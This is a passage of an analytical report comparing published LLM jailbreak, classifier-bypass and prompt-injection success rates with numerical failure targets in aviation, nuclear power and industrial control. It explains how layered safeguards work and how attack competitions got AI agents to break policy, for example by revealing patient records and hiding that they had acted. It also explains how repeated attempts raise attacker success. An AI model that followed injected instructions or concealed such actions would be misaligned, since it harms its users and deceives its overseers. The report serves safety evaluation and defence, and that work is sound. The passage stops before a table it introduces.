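# Measured Jailbreak and Classifier Bypass Rates Compared with Safety-Critical Failure Targets

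## What is a jailbreak, and what do the published bypass rates count?

A jailbreak, also called a bypass, is an input or series of inputs that gets a large language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Developers put safeguards around their most capable models because knowledge that helps a chemistry student or a network administrator can also help someone make a weapon or attack a power company.

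Nobody in the field claims to have eliminated jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested. The useful figures therefore measure how often attackers bypass safeguards and how much effort that takes. Most of these figures come from red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

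### One request, several layers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for instructions for making a nerve agent. On a well-defended product, a safety classifier checks the request first. A safety classifier is a separate detector that screens inputs, outputs or a model's internal states and blocks suspected misuse. An input classifier scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the product blocks the request and the main model never answers it.

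If the score is below the threshold, the defence depends entirely on refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described refusal training with no other safeguards as the most common set-up in early 2025.

If the model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it. In Anthropic's original constitutional classifier, a safety system that Sharma and colleagues built, the output classifier updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the reply off once the score passes a limit. Anthropic trains the system on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

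*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the layers so that a detector called a "probe" screens all traffic first. The probe needs very little extra compute because it uses numbers the model already computes internally as it writes. During a one-month trial, it passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that prompted it. A weighted combination of the probe's and classifier's scores then determines whether the system refuses. Since the probe can't refuse on its own, it can flag a lot of harmless traffic without users noticing.

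The remaining layer, offline monitoring, works after the model has answered. It involves reviewing past traffic for patterns of misuse. Anthropic lists it among the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, alongside access controls, refusal training and classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the Sharma paper, gives the example of looking for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if a weakness turns up. Monitoring can't undo the release of the nerve-agent instructions, though it may shorten the time that the technique used to get them keeps working.

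Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and an attacker needs the holes to line up. Some defences are outside the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions screening of DNA orders as one barrier to biological attacks that applies regardless of what a chatbot has said.

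Layers of defense make the published numbers harder to interpret, because testers have to decide which layers to switch on. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) points out that jailbreak research typically attacks the model alone, although real products often add filters. It argues that an attack should count as a success only if it gets past the filters and still produces harmful text. A rate from a study of the model alone measures refusal training and may be a poor guide to how well a product with classifiers resists attack.

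### Why a reusable technique matters more than one harmful answer

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry about these far more than about isolated failures. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers outsiders up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak they report. Narrow jailbreaks are not its main focus.

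Sharma and colleagues base their argument for this focus on the person they most want to stop, a non-expert attempting a long technical process. Such a person cannot check whether an answer is right, so the model has to be reliable. It also has to help with nearly all of the many steps and give specific details, because general knowledge is not enough to complete them.

In a toy model, an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 percent. With a universal jailbreak, the chance at each step is close to one, and so is the chance for the whole process. The model is presented as an illustration and assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also leaves out retries, which would raise the attacker's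 chance above 0.6 percent, perhaps by a lot.

Sources differ on what counts as "most or all." The bounty in the Sharma paper required answers to all ten of its target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and the same standard for detail. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, requires answers to more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A technique that answered seven out of eight questions would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's, so the strength of the claim "no universal jailbreak found" depends on which definition is used.

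### Five different things that published figures count

A claim that attackers "got through 3 percent of the time" is unclear unless it says what the 3 percent is a percentage of, because published figures count at least five different things. The examples here all concern one invented chatbot.

| What the figure counts | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Testers send 1,000 attack prompts and 30 draw a harmful answer: 3 percent. |
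| Success within a budget of many attempts | Testers try each of 100 harmful requests up to 50 times, and 78 get through at least once: 78 percent. |
| Serious bypasses per thousand queries | Red-teamers send 200,000 queries and find two serious bypasses: 0.01 per thousand. |
| Hours or dollars to the first universal jailbreak | A specialist finds one after 40 hours of work. |
| Share of a known attack that a patch blocks | The developer replays a reported attack 1,000 times after an update and blocks 995: 99.5 percent. |

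Most papers use "attack success rate" to mean **success per attempt**, the share of attack attempts in a test that produce a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader. This rate can vary greatly with the choice of attempts. On 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, Anthropic measured 86 percent against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4 percent with constitutional classifiers added. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's human red-teamers, Sharma and colleagues measured only about 14 percent against refusal training alone. They had discarded every synthetic prompt that failed against a model with no refusal training. The red-teamers' prompts were not filtered this way, and even the model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to only about 16 percent of them, under a stricter grading standard. Neither the 86 percent nor the 14 percent figure is a general bypass rate for Claude.

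The grader matters as well. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on each. Its errors fall differently, though, so one system scores 46 percent and the other 60. At the low end the formula has a less obvious consequence. Set $\alpha$ to zero and the measured rate equals the grader's false-alarm rate, so a perfect safeguard would appear to fail one time in a hundred if the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers.

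**Success within a budget** counts an attack on a request as successful if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published study that allowed 392 tries per request, where a 1 percent chance of success per try becomes a 98 percent chance of at least one success. That study compared its own 392-try figure with a rival method's one-try figure and concluded that its method was better.

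Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. An earlier benchmark had reported a 31 percent success rate for 160 supposedly harmful requests with one try each. With 50 tries each and no jailbreak technique, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83 percent. Their grader and settings differed from the benchmark's, and some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. If every request had a 31 percent chance of succeeding on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 50 tries, so it seems that some requests had a chance close to zero while others succeeded easily. An average per-attempt rate hides that variation, and using it as $p$ in the formula overstates an attacker's chance of success.

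The **vulnerability discovery rate** is the number of serious bypasses that red-teamers find per thousand queries. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as serious, or "high-risk", if it gets the model to answer more than five of their eight target questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found one serious bypass of their best system in about 198,000 queries, a rate of 0.005 per thousand.

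The one-in-198,000 rate describes how often a query led to finding a bypass, not the chance that a harmful question gets a harmful answer. Most of those queries were steps in a search, and an attack that answered only five of the eight questions did not count as a bypass. More importantly, once someone has found a bypass, almost all of that person's later queries may succeed until the developer notices.

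**Hours or dollars to the first universal jailbreak** measures the attacker's effort directly. AISI measures expert time, and reports a 40-fold increase in the time it took to find biological-misuse jailbreaks between two models released six months apart. FAR.AI measures cost, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates at $58 for the weakest of four models and more than $14,000 for the strongest two. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound because the testers found no universal jailbreak in those two models. Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

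Figures in hours need similar care. The Cunningham paper reports about 1,700 hours of red-teaming against its final system and a discovery time of 30 hours for the one serious bypass. The larger number is the total for everyone who took part, including people who found nothing. An hours figure also doesn't describe a model as a whole. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, put the time for one model at about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests, and stressed that robustness varies a lot between domains, providers and kinds of access.

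**The share of a known attack that a patch blocks** is published after an incident. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one attack that the developer already knew about and could train against, so it provides almost no information about the next attack, which is what an outsider would most like to know about.

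### The price of blocking more

These bypass rates would all be zero for a classifier that blocked every request, but the model would be useless. Developers instead choose a score threshold above which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more innocent questions, which are the false positives. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers by first fixing the refusal rate at 0.1 percent on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well those classifiers resisted attacks.

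A bypass rate therefore means little without the refusal rate. The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack in Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The improved version in the same paper raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. Bounty participants never attacked this version, and its robustness figures come from automated tests.

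The final system in the Cunningham paper refused 0.05 percent of queries when Anthropic ran it in the background on a month of real traffic. Over a million queries, that is 500 refusals, compared with 440,000 for the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent figure for the original system. The older design, as rebuilt for the new paper, refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. Compared with that version, the reduction in refusals is much smaller, and the gains in efficiency and robustness matter more.

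Developers sometimes choose to block more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. The June patch made the classifier flag still more requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that these include more innocent ones during routine coding and debugging.

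These figures are all very large compared with the standards of other industries. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rate of 1 percent is three orders of magnitude above 0.001 percent. In scientific notation, which writes such rates as powers of ten, $10^{-2}$ is one in a hundred and $10^{-9}$ is one in a billion.

Aviation, nuclear power and industrial control set numerical targets for dangerous failures, some as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour. None of the five jailbreak figures is a rate per hour of operation. How much do the two sets of numbers differ when converted, as far as possible, to common units, and what can we conclude from the difference?

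## What failure rates do safety-critical industries aim for, and where do the numbers come from?

The limit of one in a billion per hour comes from aviation, where it applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could cause a disaster. Industrial control, nuclear power and carmaking have their own targets in their own units. Engineers in all these industries mostly show that they meet a target by calculating from the design and the known failure rates of parts, whereas the published jailbreak rates come from attacks on working systems.

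### How aviation ties probability to severity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, sets out its targets for large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The document is an advisory circular, so manufacturers may comply with the underlying regulation in other ways. Its targets apply to "failure conditions", which are aircraft states caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The FAA allows lower probabilities for failure conditions with worse effects.

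| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ |

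Failures that have no effect on safety, such as a dead seat-back screen, have no limit. The FAA gives a number for minor conditions but doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate anything. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same classes in *CS-25 Amendment 24*, with the same limits for the three most serious. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA also plans to apply the $10^{-9}$ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

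To get the average probability per flight hour, engineers predict how many times a condition will occur over the life of every aircraft of that type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a condition with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour would occur 0.09 times on average. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of the catastrophic limit, which is that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the life of the fleet.

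The word "about" in the table means the limits are approximate. Data on component failure rates are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

A separate FAA rule with no numerical threshold forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer therefore can't comply by showing that a critical part breaks only once in a trillion hours. The agency makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use probability calculations to argue for an exception.

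### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the basis of the figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. The FAA's account of their reasoning has four steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour.
2. Roughly 10 percent of those accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gives $10^{-7}$ per hour.
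3. A new aircraft should do no worse, so all of its catastrophic failure conditions together may have a probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per hour.
4. An aircraft has at most about a hundred such conditions, and each gets an equal share of the total.

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The last step gave each condition a fixed share of the total in step 3, so that engineers could check one condition at a time. Checking the total directly would mean analysing every system on the aircraft numerically and adding up the results, which the regulators found too laborious. Britain put the per-condition limit into its general airworthiness requirements, and the FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

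All of the inputs are rough, and EASA describes the hundred conditions as an arbitrary assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand catastrophic conditions, each could meet the $10^{-9}$ limit while the total was ten times the original target. Even with a hundred conditions, all exactly at the limit, an aircraft type would have about nine disasters in the 90 million fleet hours of the earlier example. The regulators also took their starting point from the accident record of the time, asking that new aircraft be no worse than old ones, and didn't work out how much risk passengers ought to accept.

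The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft systems have proved acceptably safe in service, which it credits to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as to the calculations. It also warns that the values aren't goals or forecasts for accident rates. A manufacturer that calculates a value below $10^{-9}$ still hasn't complied if experience shows that the failure condition can happen.

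### Industrial control: failures per demand and failures per hour

In a chemical plant, a safety function might close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers design many such functions to IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic safety systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are bands of required reliability, and SIL 4 is the strictest. The software company itemis reproduces the limits for each level in two units.

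| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed. Engineers use it for functions that sit idle most of the time, such as an emergency shutdown. Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker, sets the cutoff at one demand per year. For functions that are needed more often or run continuously, engineers use the hourly failure rate.

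The two columns nearly agree at the dividing line. A shutdown system that fails on one demand in 10,000 and faces one demand a year will let through about one dangerous event in 10,000 years. Since a year has 8,760 hours, that is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. If the same system faced 10,000 demands a year, it would let through about one dangerous event every year. A probability per demand is therefore of little use for judging safety until we know how many demands there are, which matters for a chatbot that answers millions of questions.

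For a system that sits idle, the probability of failure depends heavily on how often someone tests it. A valve can seize up months before anyone needs it. If it seizes at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour and engineers test it every $T$ hours, repairing any fault they find, a fault goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours on average. The average probability of failure on demand is then approximately

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

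With $\lambda=10^{-6}$ and a test once a year, the result is about 0.004, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing the same valve monthly lowers it to about 0.0004, in the SIL 3 band.

Plant owners have to decide which level they need. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes several methods for deciding, some numerical and some qualitative, but doesn't require any particular one. The choice of method depends on the industry and the circumstances.

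### Nuclear power and cars

Nuclear regulators count accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the core overheats badly enough to damage the fuel. Large early release frequency covers only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have time to evacuate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses benchmarks of $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year for core damage and $10^{-5}$ for a large early release.

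The NRC started from the risks that people living near a plant already face, whereas aviation regulators started from the accident record. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, those people's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents, and their risk of dying of cancer caused by nuclear power should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying of cancer from other causes. The NRC uses the two benchmarks in place of these goals because the benchmarks are easier to calculate than the number of deaths around each site.

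Dividing the annual nuclear benchmarks by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about $10^{-8}$ core-damage accidents and $10^{-9}$ large early releases per hour. The large-release figure matches the aviation limit, but it covers all the accident sequences at a reactor added together, while the aviation limit covers one failure condition out of perhaps a hundred. The fairer comparison is with the $10^{-7}$ per hour that Concorde's regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures combined, which is looser than either nuclear benchmark.

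Cars have their own standard, ISO 26262, which the instrument maker PR electronics lists alongside similar standards for machinery, railways and the process industry. Car designers give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how badly people could get hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could stay in control. At ASIL D, the strictest level, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below $10^{-8}$ per hour. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year with one such system exactly at that limit, would have about four of these failures a year in total.

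### Dividing the target among layers

A system can meet a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour even if no single component is that reliable. In an example from the FAA, a disaster happens only if a backup has already failed without anyone noticing and the main system then fails in flight. The hidden failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the main system fails at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per flight hour, which multiply to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. If the main system fails at $10^{-5}$ per hour instead, the manufacturer can still meet the target by reducing the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 10,000.

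Manufacturers control hidden failures partly through inspections. The FAA accepts a design if a backup's failure rate, multiplied by the time a fault could go unnoticed, is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails at $10^{-6}$ per hour would need inspection at least every 1,000 hours.

The process industry does similar arithmetic under the name "layer of protection analysis". Take an invented chemical plant where a control fault sends the pressure in a tank too high once every ten years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve then fails to open one time in a hundred. The tank would rupture at a rate of

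$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.01=10^{-4}\ \text{per year}$$

or once in 10,000 years. If the owner will tolerate only one rupture in 200,000 years, the plant needs another layer that cuts the rate by a factor of 20. An automatic shutdown that fails on one demand in twenty is enough, and that is only SIL 1. ABB, an engineering company, gives an example involving a fire at a distillation column. The existing layers bring the likelihood down to $10^{-6}$, and a safety function that fails on one demand in a hundred brings it to $10^{-8}$.

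Failure targets also take into account how likely the emergency is. A cargo compartment fire can destroy an aircraft, and some aircraft have only one system to protect against it. The FAA then asks that any single failure that disables the system meet the limit for major conditions, about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. The limit can be that loose because the failure leads to disaster only if there is also a fire. This may be the closest parallel in aviation to chatbot safeguards, which matter only when someone asks for something harmful.

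Within a single layer, by contrast, engineers add the failure rates of the parts. A shutdown function needs a sensor, a controller and a valve, and it fails if any of them fails. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the sum has to stay within the limit for the whole function. If the three parts have rates of $3\times10^{-8}$, $1\times10^{-8}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ per hour, the total is $9\times10^{-8}$, which is just inside the band for SIL 3.

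Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several protective layers at once. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines when it flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta. Having four engines protects a plane well against one of them wearing out, but the ash reached all four together. The crew restarted engines after descending out of the ash and landed safely.

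Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the probability that redundant safety channels all fail. Suppose two channels each fail with probability $10^{-3}$. If they are independent, both fail with probability $10^{-6}$. If one failure in twenty comes from a cause that disables both, the probability is at least $0.05\times10^{-3}$, or $5\times10^{-5}$, 50 times higher. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely help. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), course notes on aircraft safety, warns that common causes often limit how reliable a complex system can be and that safety assessments often overlook them.

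The FAA addresses this problem by treating any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure. Two hydraulic systems that share a vulnerable section of pipework may therefore count as one system, and the rule against single failures applies to them. Chatbot safeguards raise a similar worry, because the same prompt goes through several of them and may get past more than one.

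### Why software has no target failure rate

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random, which software doesn't do. A program with a mistake in it fails whenever the triggering input comes up, and running copies of it on three computers doesn't help, because all three will fail in the same way at the same moment. itemis explains that the numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures and that there is no meaningful way to assign probabilities to systematic faults such as mistakes in the specification or the code.

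The FAA similarly classifies a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an "error", which may cause a failure but doesn't count as one. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing every possible state. Complex systems have too many states for that, so manufacturers may rely on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors while they build the system. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous the process has to be. EASA takes the same approach, and in *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) it listed development assurance among the parts of its guidance due for an update.

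The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for software with no effect on safety. At level A, a team must trace every requirement to code and tests. When a decision in the program depends on several conditions, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these requirements does not produce a figure for failures per hour.

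IEC 61508 has a counterpart called systematic capability, a rating of how well a component's design and development guard against systematic faults. According to ABB, a safety function must meet requirements for systematic capability and system architecture, as well as the numerical target, to achieve a SIL. A low failure rate therefore can't make up for a poor development process. If a controller's hardware is reliable enough for SIL 3 but its systematic capability is only good enough for SIL 2, engineers can't normally use it by itself in a SIL 3 function.

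The calculations also mostly leave out human error. The FAA and EASA both consider it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews or maintenance workers. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response isn't too much work, analysts can assume that the crew will respond correctly.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show how much these exclusions can matter. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software that relied on that sensor alone repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software worked as specified, but the pilots didn't respond as its designers had assumed. The FAA's 2024 circular emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law on aircraft certification.

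A safety classifier that lets a jailbreak through is usually working as it was trained to, so in aviation terms the miss looks more like the result of a development error than a random failure. It also involves a deliberate attacker, and the FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events it asks manufacturers to consider. An aircraft manufacturer would try to prevent development errors through development assurance and wouldn't assign them a rate. AI developers do measure a rate for jailbreaks, so comparing that rate with $10^{-9}$ means comparing measurements of one kind of fault with a design limit that engineers apply mainly to another.

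## How often do attacks get past refusal training alone?

When refusal training is the only barrier, published attack success rates range from a fraction of a percent to nearly 100 percent. Much of that spread comes from which prompts the testers sent and how many tries they allowed, so the same model can have a rate near either end.

### The 86 percent baseline

The cleanest comparison comes from an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, who ran the same attack prompts against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. They generated thousands of prompts around ten questions related to chemical weapons, drawing on published attacks and others found by Anthropic's red team. Against refusal training alone, 86 percent of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent when the classifiers were on.

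Anthropic's summary gives the total as 10,000 prompts, but the paper bases the result on 5,681 "held-out" attempts, which used kinds of attack that didn't appear in the classifiers' training data. The distinction matters for the classifiers, which might do better on familiar attacks, but it hardly affects the 86 percent figure, because that comes from a model without classifiers.

A language model graded each answer against a list of topics that an unguarded model typically covers. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least a quarter of those topics, included at least two distinct harmful ones, and passed a separate check that it wasn't a refusal. This is a fairly low bar, because a quarter of the relevant topics probably wouldn't get a non-expert through a long technical process. The 86 percent therefore includes many answers of limited use.

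The 14 percent figure for the human red-teamers' prompts is closer to this result than it looks. Because of the filtering, the 86 percent is a share of the attacks that would have worked on a model with no refusal training. For the human prompts, the matching share is

$$\frac{14}{16}\approx 88\%$$

The close match may be partly luck, because both inputs are rounded and the human sample had a stricter grading threshold (half the detail of an unguarded answer). But both results suggest that Claude's refusal training at the time stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Most of the human prompts failed for a different reason. Sharma and colleagues suspect that in trying to get past the classifiers, the red-teamers changed the meaning of the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the details the grader checked for.

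### Simple attacks in 2024

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had published even higher figures in May 2024. It tested four anonymised models on harmful questions from a public benchmark and a private set of its own. For each model, the researchers developed one fairly basic attack on a few questions, then tried it on questions they had held back. They asked each question five times and scored the most compliant answer. Every model complied at least once for almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports the rate as 90 to 100 percent.

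Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that the models complied with 8 to 28 percent of the private questions with no attack, 56 to 100 percent with one attempt at the attack, and close to 100 percent with five attempts. If a model complies 56 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is $1-0.44^5$, or about 98 percent. Repetition alone could therefore account for the most resistant model's rise from 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

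### Plain requests and attacks in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Recent cards report results for plain harmful requests, those without disguise or persuasion, separately from results for attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers plain requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with the classifiers and offline monitoring switched off. Through the API, the interface that software developers use, 3.66 percent of the answers were harmful. On Claude.ai, where the model also gets standing instructions about safety, the figure was 1.46 percent. The instructions also raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 0.09 to 0.47 percent.

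Opus 5 did slightly worse through the API than Anthropic's other recent models, mainly because its answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating sometimes gave too much detail. Those answers were failures, but their topics are very different from the weapons questions in the 86 percent test.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave harmful-answer rates of 2.73 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 1.24 percent for Opus 4.1. The rate fell to 0.22 percent for Opus 4.5, and a commentary titled *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* called the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to tell models apart. Opus 5's rate of 3.66 percent is more than 16 times the rate for Opus 4.5, but it's much more likely that the test got harder than that the models got worse. Anthropic updates the test between cards, and its 2025 figures for Opus 4 and 4.1 covered only English.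 When Anthropic ran five recent models through the July 2026 version, all of them scored between 2.5 and 3.7 percent.

Persistence makes a clear difference even without sophisticated attacks. On child safety, Opus 5 gave no harmful answers to plain single requests through the API. Anthropic then had another Claude model play a user with an assigned aim and tactics over longer conversations. Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86 percent of these, and the figure was 99 percent with Claude.ai's instructions. Not all the failures were jailbreaks in the usual sense. In one example, Opus 5 treated an ambiguous request for research on child grooming as well-intentioned and gave more detail than Anthropic wanted, presented as material for prevention. It refused later in the conversation, when bad intent became clearer.

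OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with deliberate attacks, again with the production safeguards off. OpenAI had attacker models generate prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then gave these prompts to Astra and its predecessors. Astra refused more often, but the test favours it because the prompts targeted the older models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. This helps rule out that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

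### Two competitions against AI agents

The largest counts of attacks come from public competitions on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Gray Swan AI, a security company, and AISI ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded if it got the agent to break a policy, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. In some scenarios, the goal was to obtain prohibited content, as in an ordinary jailbreak. Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation tested.

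The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7 percent, which is successes divided by user sessions. Dividing by attempts gives 3.4 percent. The session rate was 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1 percent for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. An indirect attack makes the agent act against its own user, unlike a request to a chatbot for dangerous help, but both require the attacker to overcome the model's training.

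Gray Swan ran a follow-up that tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people, a rate of 3.2 percent. Most scenarios required the attacker to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

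Success rates from the two competitions are not a fair test of whether agents became safer, because the second competition had different scenarios, used only the type of attack that had worked better in the first, and added the requirement to hide the result. Comparing 12.7 percent with 3.2 percent suggests a fourfold improvement, while comparing the rates per attempt, 3.4 and 3.2 percent, suggests almost none. The 2026 data also give a success rate per submission. Participants could look at the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions succeeded.

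Attackers in the 2026 competition also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

The 13 models included open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of the open-weight models had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is proprietary, so openness alone doesn't determine how well a model resists a single attempt. But someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers, and no company is watching the traffic or closing accounts, so only the cost of computing limits the number of attempts.

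More capable models weren't reliably harder to break in either competition. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o but wasn't proportionally more robust. Training specifically against attacks may help more. In OpenAI's automated test of indirect prompt injection, the attack success rate fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's evaluations for this test, so a different kind of attacker might well do better.

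### What more attempts do to a low rate

A rate of 0.21 or 1 percent sounds low until the attacker tries again. If each attempt independently succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

The table applies the same calculation to some of the rates above.

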